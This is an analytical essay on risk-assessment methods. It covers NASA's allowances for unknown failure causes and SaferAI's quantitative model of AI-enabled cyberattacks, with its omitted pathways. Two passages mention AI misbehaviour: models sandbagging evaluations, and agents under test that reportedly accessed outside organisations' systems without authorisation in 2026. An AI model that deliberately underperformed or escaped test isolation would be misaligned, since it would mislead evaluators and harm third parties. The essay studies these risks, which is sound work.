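| About 10 | Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, technology well beyond experience | Soyuz and Molniya |

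Complexity raises K because a fault can spread between subsystems that engineers analysed separately, as when gas from Challenger's booster reached the tank. New technology, or an old design scaled beyond what its designers understand, is more likely to contain undiscovered defects. Dividing responsibility between organisations also adds risk. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one organisation's software used metric units and another's used imperial.

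Benjamin and colleagues chose a ratio instead of a fixed addition because fixes for known risks often reduce unknown ones as well. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the orbiter's surface in space for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from small meteoroids.

### From a calculated risk to an adjusted one

Suppose a PRA for a new crewed vehicle gives a 1 in 500 chance of losing the crew, or 0.002. The vehicle uses new technology, its schedule is tight, and managers give cost the same weight as safety, so K is 5:

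0.002 × 5 = 0.01

The adjusted risk is 1 in 100, and the missing causes contribute four-fifths of it. NASA's handbook does the same calculation in reverse, dividing a threshold of 0.01 by 5 to get a limit of 0.002 on the calculated risk, which this vehicle would just meet.

With a stricter threshold of 1 in 150, the vehicle passes if K is 3, which gives a risk of 1 in 167, but fails if K is 5. In the guidelines, the Atlas row and the row for the Shuttle as flown differ mainly in whether time pressure is "moderate" or "significant". Analysts could disagree in good faith about which applies, and a project under pressure has a reason to choose "moderate".

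The margin also works only if NASA sets the threshold independently of it. In a longer example, the handbook derives an achievable threshold for a crewed vehicle in low Earth orbit. It starts from the Shuttle's known risk of about 0.02, multiplies by a K of 2 for missing causes, and multiplies by 0.2 because an escape system would save the crew in about 80% of failures. The resulting threshold is 0.008, and dividing it by K gives a limit of 0.004 on the calculated risk. K cancels out, so the limit would be 0.004 whether K was 2 or 10. A larger K would only raise the total risk that NASA tolerates.

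### How well the comparison systems support the multiple

The guidelines take the ratios for the older rockets from counted failures but the Shuttle's from Benjamin's edited model. The Shuttle's flight record alone would have suggested no early excess of failures, since none of its first five flights failed and only one of its first 94 did. The Shuttle's ratio also depends on the flight chosen, and is about 3.5 for the first, 5 before the 25th and 3 before the 87th. The guidelines base the row with a K of 2 on Delta, even though Delta's record gave a K of about 1.

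Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of analysing the same launches give significantly higher or lower early failure rates. Most of the rockets never had a PRA, so the researchers had no calculated risk to compare with the failures. They inferred the split between known and missing causes from the way the failure rate fell.

They also fit a smooth curve to the decline, in which total risk halves after about 40 flights. By that curve, the Shuttle's risk should have dropped by about 36% over its first 25 flights, but Hamlin found almost no improvement. Flying a vehicle removes a hidden cause of failure only if something goes wrong and engineers fix it, so a programme that relaxes its margin based on the number of flights could relax it too early.

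Setting the margin as a multiple of the calculated risk creates another difficulty. If analysts overlook known causes that account for half the risk, they halve both the calculated risk and the allowance for missing causes. To help prevent this, the guidelines require a full-scope PRA whose result is consistent with experience of similar systems. That condition is sensible, but it means that analysts need a good reference class before they can use the multiple.

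NASA's handbook addresses some of this by presenting its example as a way of thinking, without arguing for particular values. It also describes the margin as a best estimate, because a high-confidence limit on unknown risks would be hard to justify. This is a fair defence of the method, and for a new vehicle, a K of 1 would be harder to defend than 3 or 5. However, a best estimate leaves a substantial chance that the true risk exceeds the adjusted figure.

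### An extra branch for unidentified causes

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put the allowance inside the PRA. A fault tree breaks each failure down into its causes. They add one more branch, "unknown failure causes", wherever a failure has been broken down in this way. (Builders of causal networks call a similar device a leak term.)

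Let K now stand for the known causes, U for the unknown ones and T for the total. If known and unknown failures occur independently, then

P_T = P_K + P_U − P_K × P_U

and therefore

P_U = (P_T − P_K) / (1 − P_K)

A PRA gives P_K, but analysts need another source for P_T. Everett and Dezfuli use experience with similar systems. For example, rocket failure rates have historically levelled off at around one in 200 launches, so a claim that a new rocket will fail less than once in 500 launches would be hard to believe.

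They then treat the PRA's result as evidence about P_T. The strength of that evidence depends on a completeness factor C = P_K/P_T, the share of the total risk that the PRA has found. C is uncertain, so it has a probability distribution too. Bayes' rule combines this distribution with the prior belief about P_T and the PRA's result.

The paper's example uses deliberately large probabilities:

| Quantity | Mean | Standard deviation |
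|---|---|---|
| Failure probability from the PRA | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Prior belief about the total | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Completeness of the PRA | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Updated belief about the total | 0.32 | 0.079 |

A rough check is consistent with this result. If a PRA captures 30% of the risk and gives a probability of 0.10, the total is about 0.33. The prior belief was 0.30, and the updated mean of 0.32 lies between the two. At that mean, the unknown branch has a probability of about (0.32 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.24, more than twice that of all the known causes combined. If the acceptable limit were 0.25, a manager who saw only the PRA would have little reason to worry, but under the updated belief the risk would probably exceed the limit.

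### How much the completeness prior decides

Everett and Dezfuli's slides for the paper describe the mean completeness of 0.3 as roughly consistent with the handbook's guidelines for a new system like the Shuttle. A K of 3 corresponds to a completeness of 0.33, and a K of 5 to 0.2. The doubts about the comparison systems therefore apply to the Bayesian method too. If the prior belief about total risk comes from the same rockets, the calculation also counts some of the evidence twice.

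The choice of mean completeness has a large effect. An approximate recalculation reproduces the published mean of 0.32 when the mean completeness is 0.3, but gives about 0.19 when it is 0.6, with the same PRA and the same prior belief about the total. With a flat prior on the total, the result would depend almost entirely on the completeness factor.

Everett and Dezfuli's treatment of the PRA's own uncertainty is also debatable. When they update the total, they treat the PRA's distribution as 100 separate samples, which leaves an uncertainty of only about 0.005 in the PRA's mean, although the samples all come from one analysis. They also have to decide whether P_K and P_U tend to be high together. Poor safety management could raise both, but a novel cause might be unrelated to anything in the model. They assume complete correlation in their worked calculation of P_U because that simplifies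 the mathematics.

An advantage of the extra branch is that successful flights can change it. A run of successes hardly affects a PRA built from component data, but it makes a large unknown risk less likely. Suppose Shuttle analysts in 1981 had given equal weight to a risk of 1 in 12 and a risk of 1 in 42. After the 24 successful flights before Challenger, Bayes' rule would have cut the weight on 1 in 12 from 50% to 18%. The update would have been correct given the evidence, but it would have moved their estimate away from the retrospective figure just before the accident. Their average estimate would still have been 1 in 29, far more cautious than NASA's 1 in 10,000.

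Everett and Dezfuli answer the objection that the method demands too many judgements by arguing that an ordinary PRA makes the same judgements implicitly. It sets completeness to 1 everywhere, the most optimistic value possible. This is a strong argument against leaving the branch out, because assigning zero probability to unknown causes is also a guess. It does not help much in choosing between 0.3 and 0.6. That choice has to be based on accident histories of systems whose analysts also made predictions.

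### Use in later programmes

In its 2014 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, warned that the risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than calculated, especially on early flights. It called for "a healthy margin" between the PRA's result and the minimum acceptable level of safety. But Benjamin and colleagues observe that NASA's policies encouraged PRA without requiring such a margin, and they report no programme that had made approval depend on one.

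NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which buys flights to the International Space Station, limited the risk of losing a crew to 1 in 1,000 during ascent and 1 in 200 for a full 210-day mission. Companies had to use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to show that they met these limits. *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9* (Everett and Dezfuli, 2016) called a PRA result "scant evidence" of the actual risk.

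They made their own forecast without listing any causes of failure. They combined Falcon 9's record of 18 successful flights followed by one failure with a prior for how quickly rockets improve, based partly on the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV. Their average forecast for the chance of failure on the next flight was 6.2%. An escape system that saved 80 to 90% of crews would still leave a crew risk of between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160, far above the limit for ascent. Even with no further failures, the average forecast would not have met that limit until flight 129.

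Changing the priors did not alter the paper's main conclusion, but the paper did not cover uncertainty about the growth equation itself. Falcon 9 has since flown hundreds of times with very few failures. A forecast based on older rockets can include causes of failure that a PRA misses, but it may overstate the risk of a vehicle that improves faster than they did.

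## A quantitative model of AI-enabled cyberattack risk and the pathways it omits

Rocket engineers can check a calculated risk against decades of launches, but analysts of AI risk have very little data on harm that AI systems have caused, and the systems change quickly. AI companies have mostly tested what their models can do and tied safeguards to the results, for example by adding protections if a model passes a certain test of hacking skill. Such a threshold gives no estimate of how much harm is likely or how much the protections would reduce it.

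In December 2025 the non-profit organisation SaferAI published a method for making such estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment and hope to support claims such as "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual cyber damage". Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their basic formula for the expected yearly damage from one kind of attack is

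R = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success.

### Six steps from scenarios to a distribution

Analysts begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack method. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations, of which Murray and colleagues kept nine for the cyber study. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped unrealistic combinations, near-duplicates and attacks where they expected AI to help very little. The nine range from amateur phishing through ransomware to sabotage of electricity companies and state espionage.

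To model each scenario, they then divide P into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Where several techniques could each achieve a step, an OR gate combines them. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities feeding into it.

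SaferAI next estimates a baseline, the value each number would have if attackers got no useful help from AI. It draws on sources including police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, and an expert reviews every model. To test this review, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that experts notice wrong numbers, but it comes from a single reviewer and does not show that experts would notice a missing pathway.

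To connect the model to AI, analysts choose benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each.

Experts then estimate how AI would change the baseline. For each selected task, they assume that an AI system can solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate, for instance, the probability that an attacker with full access to the system would break into a company. Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached took part, and they revised their estimates after discussing them.

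This took so much work that the human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the others, SaferAI had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%, and the increase in total risk implied by its estimates was in some cases less than a tenth of the human figure.

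The last step propagates the parameter uncertainty by random (Monte Carlo) sampling, as in the reactor studies. For each sample, the computer picks one expert at random and draws every factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers. The output is a distribution of expected yearly damage.

With the AI systems of late 2025, the calculated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for ransomware attacks on large companies and for state espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of their intervals. They fitted quantities with a PERT distribution, whose mean is

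μ = (a + 4m + b)/6

for a minimum a, a most likely value m and a maximum b. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 70 with a most likely value of 10. Its mean is 18. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 5 to 20, the mean falls to 12. The calculated risk goes down even though the expert's best guess went up. SaferAI recommends against using the exact results for decisions at this stage.

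### The numbers for one ransomware scenario

The human experts worked on a scenario in which criminal groups of about ten people break into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its public-facing software, copy its data, encrypt its systems and demand a ransom. The table gives the published baseline, without any help from AI.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
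|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Move to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collect the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep control from outside | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
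| Encrypt the systems | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Obtain a ransom | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt gets as far as encryption, and a 1.9% chance that it also earns a ransom. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would encrypt the systems of about 130 companies a year and collect about 38 ransoms. (The full model samples the distributions, so its averages differ from these figures.)

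These intervals are wide enough that the number of attempts in a year could be as low as 75, if both factors are at the low end of their ranges, or as high as 20,000, if both are at the high end. Even this range leaves out some possibilities, as we can see from how SaferAI estimated the number of groups.

SaferAI started from 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware rented from larger gangs. It assumed that about 200 were groups of the right size, that 40% of those groups attacked companies of this size, that 40% of the groups that did so both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. That left about ten groups. For the low and high estimates, SaferAI changed the percentages but kept the starting figure of 700.

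That figure came from assumed numbers of affiliates for eight ransomware gangs, although the same document estimates that about 80 gangs were active. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total would roughly double and the scenario would have about 20 groups. The published interval of 1 to 40 would still include 20, but only because the percentages were so uncertain.

Each filter also removes real attacks. This scenario leaves out ransomware attacks that begin with stolen passwords. In the industry survey that SaferAI used, those made up 30% of ransomware incidents at companies of about this size, slightly more than attacks through software flaws. Murray and colleagues explain that they often had to narrow a scenario to make its numbers accurate, and that covering much more of the total risk would take many more models. Adding up the nine results would therefore not give the total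 risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and SaferAI does not claim that it would.

### Every sample uses the same network

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues explain that the experts' intervals express their uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". The sampling loops only over the parameters, so the steps, the gates and the list of scenarios stay the same in every sample. The distribution of damage therefore omits uncertainty about the model's structure, as does a temperature band from 59 runs of a reactor code.

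Drawing all the values in a sample from the same expert is sensible, because an expert who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others too, and mixing answers from different experts would hide this. But the method leaves out the link between N and P, even though more criminals would probably attempt an attack that had become more likely to succeed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

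The intervals may also be unreliable as measures of parameter uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Better-calibrated experts would make the intervals more reliable but would not change the model's structure.

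The cyber report notes that the ransomware gang Cl0p, once known for both stealing and encrypting data, increasingly only steals it. If the scenario counted data theft alone as a success, the encryption step would drop out, raising the success probability from 6.4% to 8.0%. The filter for groups that both steal and encrypt data would also drop out, leaving about 23 groups instead of ten. These changes to the model's structure would raise the predicted number of successful attacks from about 130 a year to about 370, with no change in any of the remaining estimates.

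Analysts can bound the error from some simplifications, but not the error from leaving out a pathway that nobody has put in the network. For example, to save the experts' time, SaferAI did not ask them how AI would change any step with a baseline of at least 85%. If AI made all four such steps in the table certain to succeed, the probability of reaching encryption would rise by a factor of 1.7, so these steps cannot account for a tenfold increase in P.

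Splitting an attack into more steps can make such omissions more likely. An expert estimating the overall chance that a state breaks into a network can draw on a general sense of how often states succeed, including by unusual means that estimates for three named techniques will leave out. Murray and colleagues recognise this trade-off and advise against splitting a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than it removes. More detail helps defenders see which step to block, but makes the model depend more on a complete list of techniques.

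### The effect of a leak term

A leak term gives a node of a causal network what NASA's extra branch gives a fault tree, a probability for unlisted causes. If an attacker can succeed through any of several independent pathways with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and λ is the leak, then

P = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Murray and colleagues write in the methodology paper that a model would normally include this leak term and that they do not claim to have listed every path to success. They set the leak to zero for simplicity in this initial work.

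An invented example shows what this choice can do. Suppose a network lists three independent pathways, each with a 2% chance of success in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

Now suppose that unlisted pathways have a combined chance of 5%. The total becomes

1 − 0.95 × 0.98³ = 10.6%

Experts cannot reveal this difference through their intervals for the three pathways, because each interval describes uncertainty about only one of those pathways. Suppose they give each pathway a 90% interval from 1% to 3%. Sampling the pathways independently gives a total between about 4.2% and 7.5% in 90% of samples. Even if all three were at 3%, the total would be only 8.7%. Each pathway would have to be at 3.7% to produce a total of 10.6%, and an expert who correctly believes that the figure is 2% has no reason to give an estimate that high.

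Asking more experts would make the 5.9% more precise. If they also widened their intervals to allow for unknown risks, the total might be closer to the truth, but the model would wrongly attribute the extra risk to the three listed pathways. A defender who used it to set priorities would spend too much on those pathways.

A leak can matter even more in a long chain of steps. SaferAI also sets the leak to zero where every step has to succeed. There, the leak is the chance that an attacker reaches the goal without completing the listed steps. In a hypothetical attack with ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the overall probability of success is 0.6%. A 1% leak raises it to 1.6%, about 2.6 times as high. The same leak raises the ransomware scenario's probability from 6.4% to 7.3%, an increase of only about 15%. Unlisted routes affect the result most when the listed route is unlikely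 to succeed, so a zero leak is most questionable for rare attacks by very capable groups.

It is hard to choose a value for the leak. In the example with three pathways, raising the leak from zero to 10% raises the total from 5.9% to 15.3%, a wider range than the experts' intervals produce. SaferAI had no accident record from which to estimate the leak, and a made-up value would have made the result look complete when it wasn't. But leaving the leak out sets it to zero, which is also a guess, as Everett and Dezfuli argued about ordinary risk assessments.

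### Extreme losses and underestimated capabilities

Both papers warn that the method probably handles extreme losses badly. The experts gave ranges for average values, which are a poor guide to how much individual attacks vary. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 attacks on a utility cost $1 million each and the last costs $10 billion. The mean is about $11 million, but an expert thinking of a typical attack might give a range of $500,000 to $3 million and miss most of the expected damage. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling the tails separately.

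Every scenario uses the same benchmark scores, so an error in them would affect all the scenarios together. Testers sometimes get less out of an AI system than a determined attacker would, which is called under-elicitation. They may put in too little effort, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues describe under-elicitation as a massive common cause of underestimation, and expect that its probability would dominate every other parameter in the model.

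Suppose that with the measured capability, AI multiplies the risk in each scenario by 1.5, and that with the system's real capability it would multiply it by 5. If there is a one-in-five chance that the testers missed the real capability, the expected multiplier is

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2

The expected risk is then 47% higher in every scenario. Adding scenarios does not average this error out, because they all share it. If nine equal scenarios had independent errors of 30% each, the error in their sum would be about 10%, but if they shared the same 30% error, it would stay at 30%.

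The network could represent part of this uncertainty because it accepts either a fixed benchmark score or a distribution over scores. The published results use fixed scores, with one setting for the best systems available in October 2025 and another for a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. A distribution would spread the results over several capability levels, but someone would still have to judge how likely the tests were to have missed something.

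Some of the model's other simplifications raise its estimates. SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, so the model excludes any protection from the system's safeguards. It also leaves out new defences, including those that use AI. Overall, the model could therefore overestimate or underestimate risk, and even if it underestimates extreme losses, it does not necessarily underestimate ordinary ones.

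### Choosing scenarios for the next twelve months

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. Experts had suggested that AI might create quite different ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. (An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.) The researchers did look for novelty when selecting scenarios, and some of the nine contain new elements, but each starts with a familiar kind of attacker.

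They defend the omission by arguing that the models cover the next twelve months, when novel scenarios will probably make up a fairly small part of the risk. This is plausible for average losses. Criminal groups already have profitable methods, and cybercrime costs an estimated hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so a new type of attack would have to cause billions in damage to reach even 1% of the total.

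The defence is weaker for the chance of a very large loss, which SaferAI also wants its method to estimate. Suppose that in a given year the listed scenarios almost never cause more than $100 billion of damage, and a novel one has a 1% chance of causing $150 billion. The novel scenario adds $1.5 billion to the expected damage, a small share of the total, but it accounts for nearly all the probability that damage exceeds $100 billion.

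It is also weaker for the hypothetical system that can solve every benchmark task. The experts imagined what attackers could do with abilities no AI system then had, but the list of attacks stayed the same. If AI becomes that capable, new kinds of attack are also more likely, so the list is least reliable where the model estimates the largest increases in risk.

The formula makes new kinds of attack hard to add. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody does this today, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, and no multiplier for AI can raise them. Analysts would have to estimate the new numbers directly, with no history to start from. Murray and colleagues say that entirely novel threats, which the cyber report calls unknown unknowns, would need a different approach.

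### AI agents that reached outside systems during tests

A partial test of the twelve-month defence came soon, in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported incidents in which AI agents being tested accessed the systems of outside organisations without authorisation.

None of SaferAI's nine scenarios describes such an event. Each begins with a criminal group, an individual or a state that chooses to attack, and N counts those attackers. The 2026 incidents began with tests. The frequency of such incidents depends on how many tests the companies run, how well they isolate the agents, and what the agents do when the isolation fails. The cyber models have no parameter for any of these factors, so an expert could have given perfect estimates for all nine scenarios without assigning any probability to the incidents.

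The incidents are good evidence that the list left out a pathway that could occur within a year. That pathway was not an unknown unknown, because SaferAI's experts had already named an AI agent as a possible new attacker, and the methodology paper proposes using the method for loss of control as well as misuse. The cyber report covers misuse by people, as its title indicates, so the incidents arguably fall outside its scope. But a company that uses the nine scenarios to decide whether its next model is safe to test or release still needs to account for such incidents, because they can harm outside organisations whether or not a human intended it.

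The incidents do not refute SaferAI's estimates of damage from human misuse, because they provide no data on how many ransomware groups exist, how often those groups break into a company, or how much their victims lose. They also do not disprove the claim that novel scenarios are a small part of the risk, because a few incidents can occur while their share of total harm stays small. Testing that claim would require comparing losses from such incidents with losses from ordinary cybercrime over the same period.

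They could still affect the estimates indirectly. If an agent can get into a real organisation's systems during a test, a criminal with a similar agent might be able to as well. Experts could reasonably consider this when they next estimate how much AI helps an attacker break in. How far they should revise their numbers would depend on how well the organisation was defended and how much help the agent had.

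Analysts can now add the missing scenario. A simple version would estimate expected annual damage by multiplying the number of test runs in a year by the chance that isolation fails, the chance that the agent then enters an outside system, and the average damage per incident. With invented values of 10,000 runs, a 1 in 1,000 chance that isolation fails and a 1 in 10 chance that the agent then enters an outside system, analysts would expect one incident a year. But this treats the failure of isolation as independent of the agent. A more capable agent may be better at both finding the flaw and exploiting it, so both probabilities could rise together. Analysts who took them from tests of weaker agents would then underestimate the risk.

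## Proposals for AI risk models whose structure is uncertain

SaferAI's cyber models share their main weaknesses with other attempts to quantify AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts and the team's own later analysis. It reports that current models may be lower bounds on risk, that most treat their parameters as independent, and that analysts lack the outcome data needed to check them. These findings are judgements rather than measurements, but the team includes designers of three of the methods under review, including SaferAI's, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

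### Why a lower bound cannot show that a limit is met

Analysts can model only a few of the ways in which AI might cause harm. The total risk is

R = R_listed + R_missing

and the model estimates only R_listed. Imagine a regulator that tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-enabled attack costing more than $1 billion. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 2,000, the total stays within the limit only if the missing ones add less than another 1 in 2,000, and the model contains no information about them. If the listed scenarios add up to 1 in 500, the total exceeds the limit whatever the missing ones contribute. A lower bound can therefore show that a system fails the limit, but not that it passes.

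This reasoning assumes that the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high. SaferAI's models leave out the AI system's safeguards and any new defences, so they could overstate the risk from the listed scenarios by more than the missing scenarios would add. Leaving out scenarios does not by itself make an estimate a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues therefore want research on how to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

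Lower bounds are still useful for choosing between safeguards. If a safeguard removes a risk of 1 in 5,000 from the listed scenarios, it removes at least that much from the total, unless it drives attackers to a route outside the model. Attackers have a reason to switch routes, so these comparisons are more reliable for accidents than for attacks.

Adding detail to the listed scenarios would not help much. Workshop participants doubted that current data justify more complex models, because a detailed model built on sparse evidence can give "a false sense of accuracy".

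### One capability behind many steps

An attack might need five steps, each of which succeeds half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to rise together. A system that is good at creating malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

In an extreme case, one shared capability determines the chance of success at every step. If the capability is strong, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and if it is weak, each succeeds 10% of the time. If both are equally likely, the chance that all five steps succeed is

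½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

The average for each step is still 50%, so an expert who estimates the steps one at a time would give the same five answers in both cases. The table also includes an intermediate case.

| Chance of each step if the capability is strong / weak | Average per step | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 70% / 30% | 50% | 8.5% |
| 90% / 10% | 50% | 29.5% |

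Assuming independence can also make the calculated risk too high. If the five steps are instead alternative routes, any one of which is enough, independence gives a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. The extreme case of shared capability gives only 70%, because a weak system tends to fail on every route.

The 29.5% figure averages two very different situations. With a strong capability the attack succeeds 59% of the time, and with a weak one it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A test that showed which situation applies would be far more useful than better estimates of the individual steps.

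Touzet and colleagues review several tools for representing dependence between parameters, including copulas, which are functions that join separately estimated distributions with a chosen degree of dependence. But analysts have to choose that degree, potentially for every pair of parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 pairs, and the 12 factors in SaferAI's ransomware baseline have 66.

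Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about these extra numbers can defeat the purpose of adding them. This is a good reason to keep models small, but it does not justify reporting 3% in the example above. An analyst with no data on the dependence could report that the answer is between 3% and 30%, depending on how much the steps have in common.

### Bayesian networks built around a threshold

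A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause with fewer numbers than listing every combination of outcomes. In the five-step example, analysts would draw one node for the capability and connect it to a node for each step. They would need 11 probabilities, one for the capability being strong and two for each step. Specifying every combination of the five outcomes would take 31.

Earlier in 2026, Jackson, Raman and other colleagues had proposed building such a network around a regulatory decision. SaferAI follows particular attacks step by step and calculates the damage. The threshold network instead contains the variables that together determine whether an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set level of risk. It outputs a probability, and a regulator could decide in advance what value would require a developer to pause deployment or undergo an audit. Defences have their own nodes, so analysts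 can calculate how much a particular control lowers the probability.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The number of probabilities a node needs grows exponentially with the number of its causes. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs 8, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, although attackers and defenders respond to each other. Analysts can copy the network for each period, so that this month's attacks affect next month's defences, but this takes many more parameters.

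The network handles dependence better than a simple chain of steps, but it can still omit pathways. If analysts leave out a pathway and set the leak term to zero, the model assigns that pathway zero probability. A fixed trigger makes this omission more serious, because a developer whose result falls just below the trigger has no duty to act.

### Several models, and the source of their weights

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, because a model that works for deciding whether a system crosses a threshold may work poorly for comparing safeguards. They suggest keeping models with different structures even for a single question, and comparing or averaging the results.

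Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to combine such models, and Draper's variance formula describes the spread of the result. After some outcomes are known, the weight of model i is

wᵢ ∝ πᵢ × Lᵢ

where πᵢ is its prior probability and Lᵢ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Weather forecasters see new outcomes every day, so a poor model soon loses weight. Jackson and colleagues cite evidence that averaging produces well-calibrated weather forecasts. For catastrophes caused by AI, analysts have almost no outcomes to score. Lᵢ is then nearly the same for every model, and the weights remain whatever the analysts first chose.

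Several years without a catastrophic attack would change the weights on competing models very little. If model A gives a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of such an attack, model B gives 1 in 20, and analysts trust them equally, the average is 2.6%. After five years without an attack, B's weight would fall only from 50% to 44%. The weight would take 59 such years to fall below 5%, and by then neither model would describe the AI systems in use.

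The average can also hide an important disagreement between the models. If the limit is 1 in 100, the system passes under A and fails under B, and it fails on the average only because of B. A regulator could avoid choosing weights by requiring the system to pass under every credible model. Someone would still have to decide which models are credible, but that decision may be easier to defend than a weight of 50%.

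Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on absolute numbers. Two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order. That shared ranking helps in deciding how to spend a security budget, but it does not show whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models share their sources. Two teams that use the same catalogue of attack steps, the same benchmarks and the same language model as a simulated expert could easily make the same mistake.

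Researchers can partly check a model by running a randomised trial to measure how much an AI system helps novices with one task, then comparing the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Analysts can also vary each input to see which ones matter. These checks can reveal errors in the steps the model lists, but the trial will not test a route that the model omits.

Past incidents are of limited help in building AI risk models. Reports of software vulnerabilities usually do not record whether AI contributed to an attack, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. Analysts also need attacks carried out without AI as a baseline, and these will become harder to find as AI becomes a routine tool.

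### Searching for hazards from the AI system outwards

A different approach is to improve the list of scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with the properties of the AI system instead of familiar attacks. It sorts these properties into capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (the actions that the system's tools and access make possible). A fourth category covers the areas of society that the system could harm.

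Assessors consider how each property could cause harm, both if the system performs well and if it performs badly. They look for combinations of properties, trace pathways forward to possible harms, and work backwards from harms to the properties that could enable them. They then place each pathway's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

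This search could find pathways that SaferAI's models omit. All nine of SaferAI's scenarios start with a human attacker. An assessor who starts instead with an agent's ability to exploit software flaws and its access to a network might also consider what happens if nobody intends an attack, as in the test incidents of 2026. That connection is easy to make in hindsight, and assessors might still have given the pathway little attention beforehand.

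The number of combinations is a practical obstacle. A system with 40 relevant properties has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so assessors have to prioritise. They may pass over an unfamiliar combination because it looks unlikely. They also cannot systematically examine a property that is missing from the taxonomy.

The broad bands avoid false precision. If ten separate risks each have a yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, their total lies between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But this tenfold range covers only uncertainty about those ten risks, and the report card can still omit the largest risk.

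Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards that people understand but assessors have overlooked from unknown unknowns, which nobody has recognised or understood. A systematic search is well suited to finding overlooked hazards. For unknown unknowns, they recommend repeated assessment and an "ample buffer" in the assessed risk. NASA's researchers could estimate a similar allowance from the failures of earlier rockets, but AI analysts have no comparable record, so the size of the buffer would depend heavily on judgement.

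### Writing catastrophes and costing them separately

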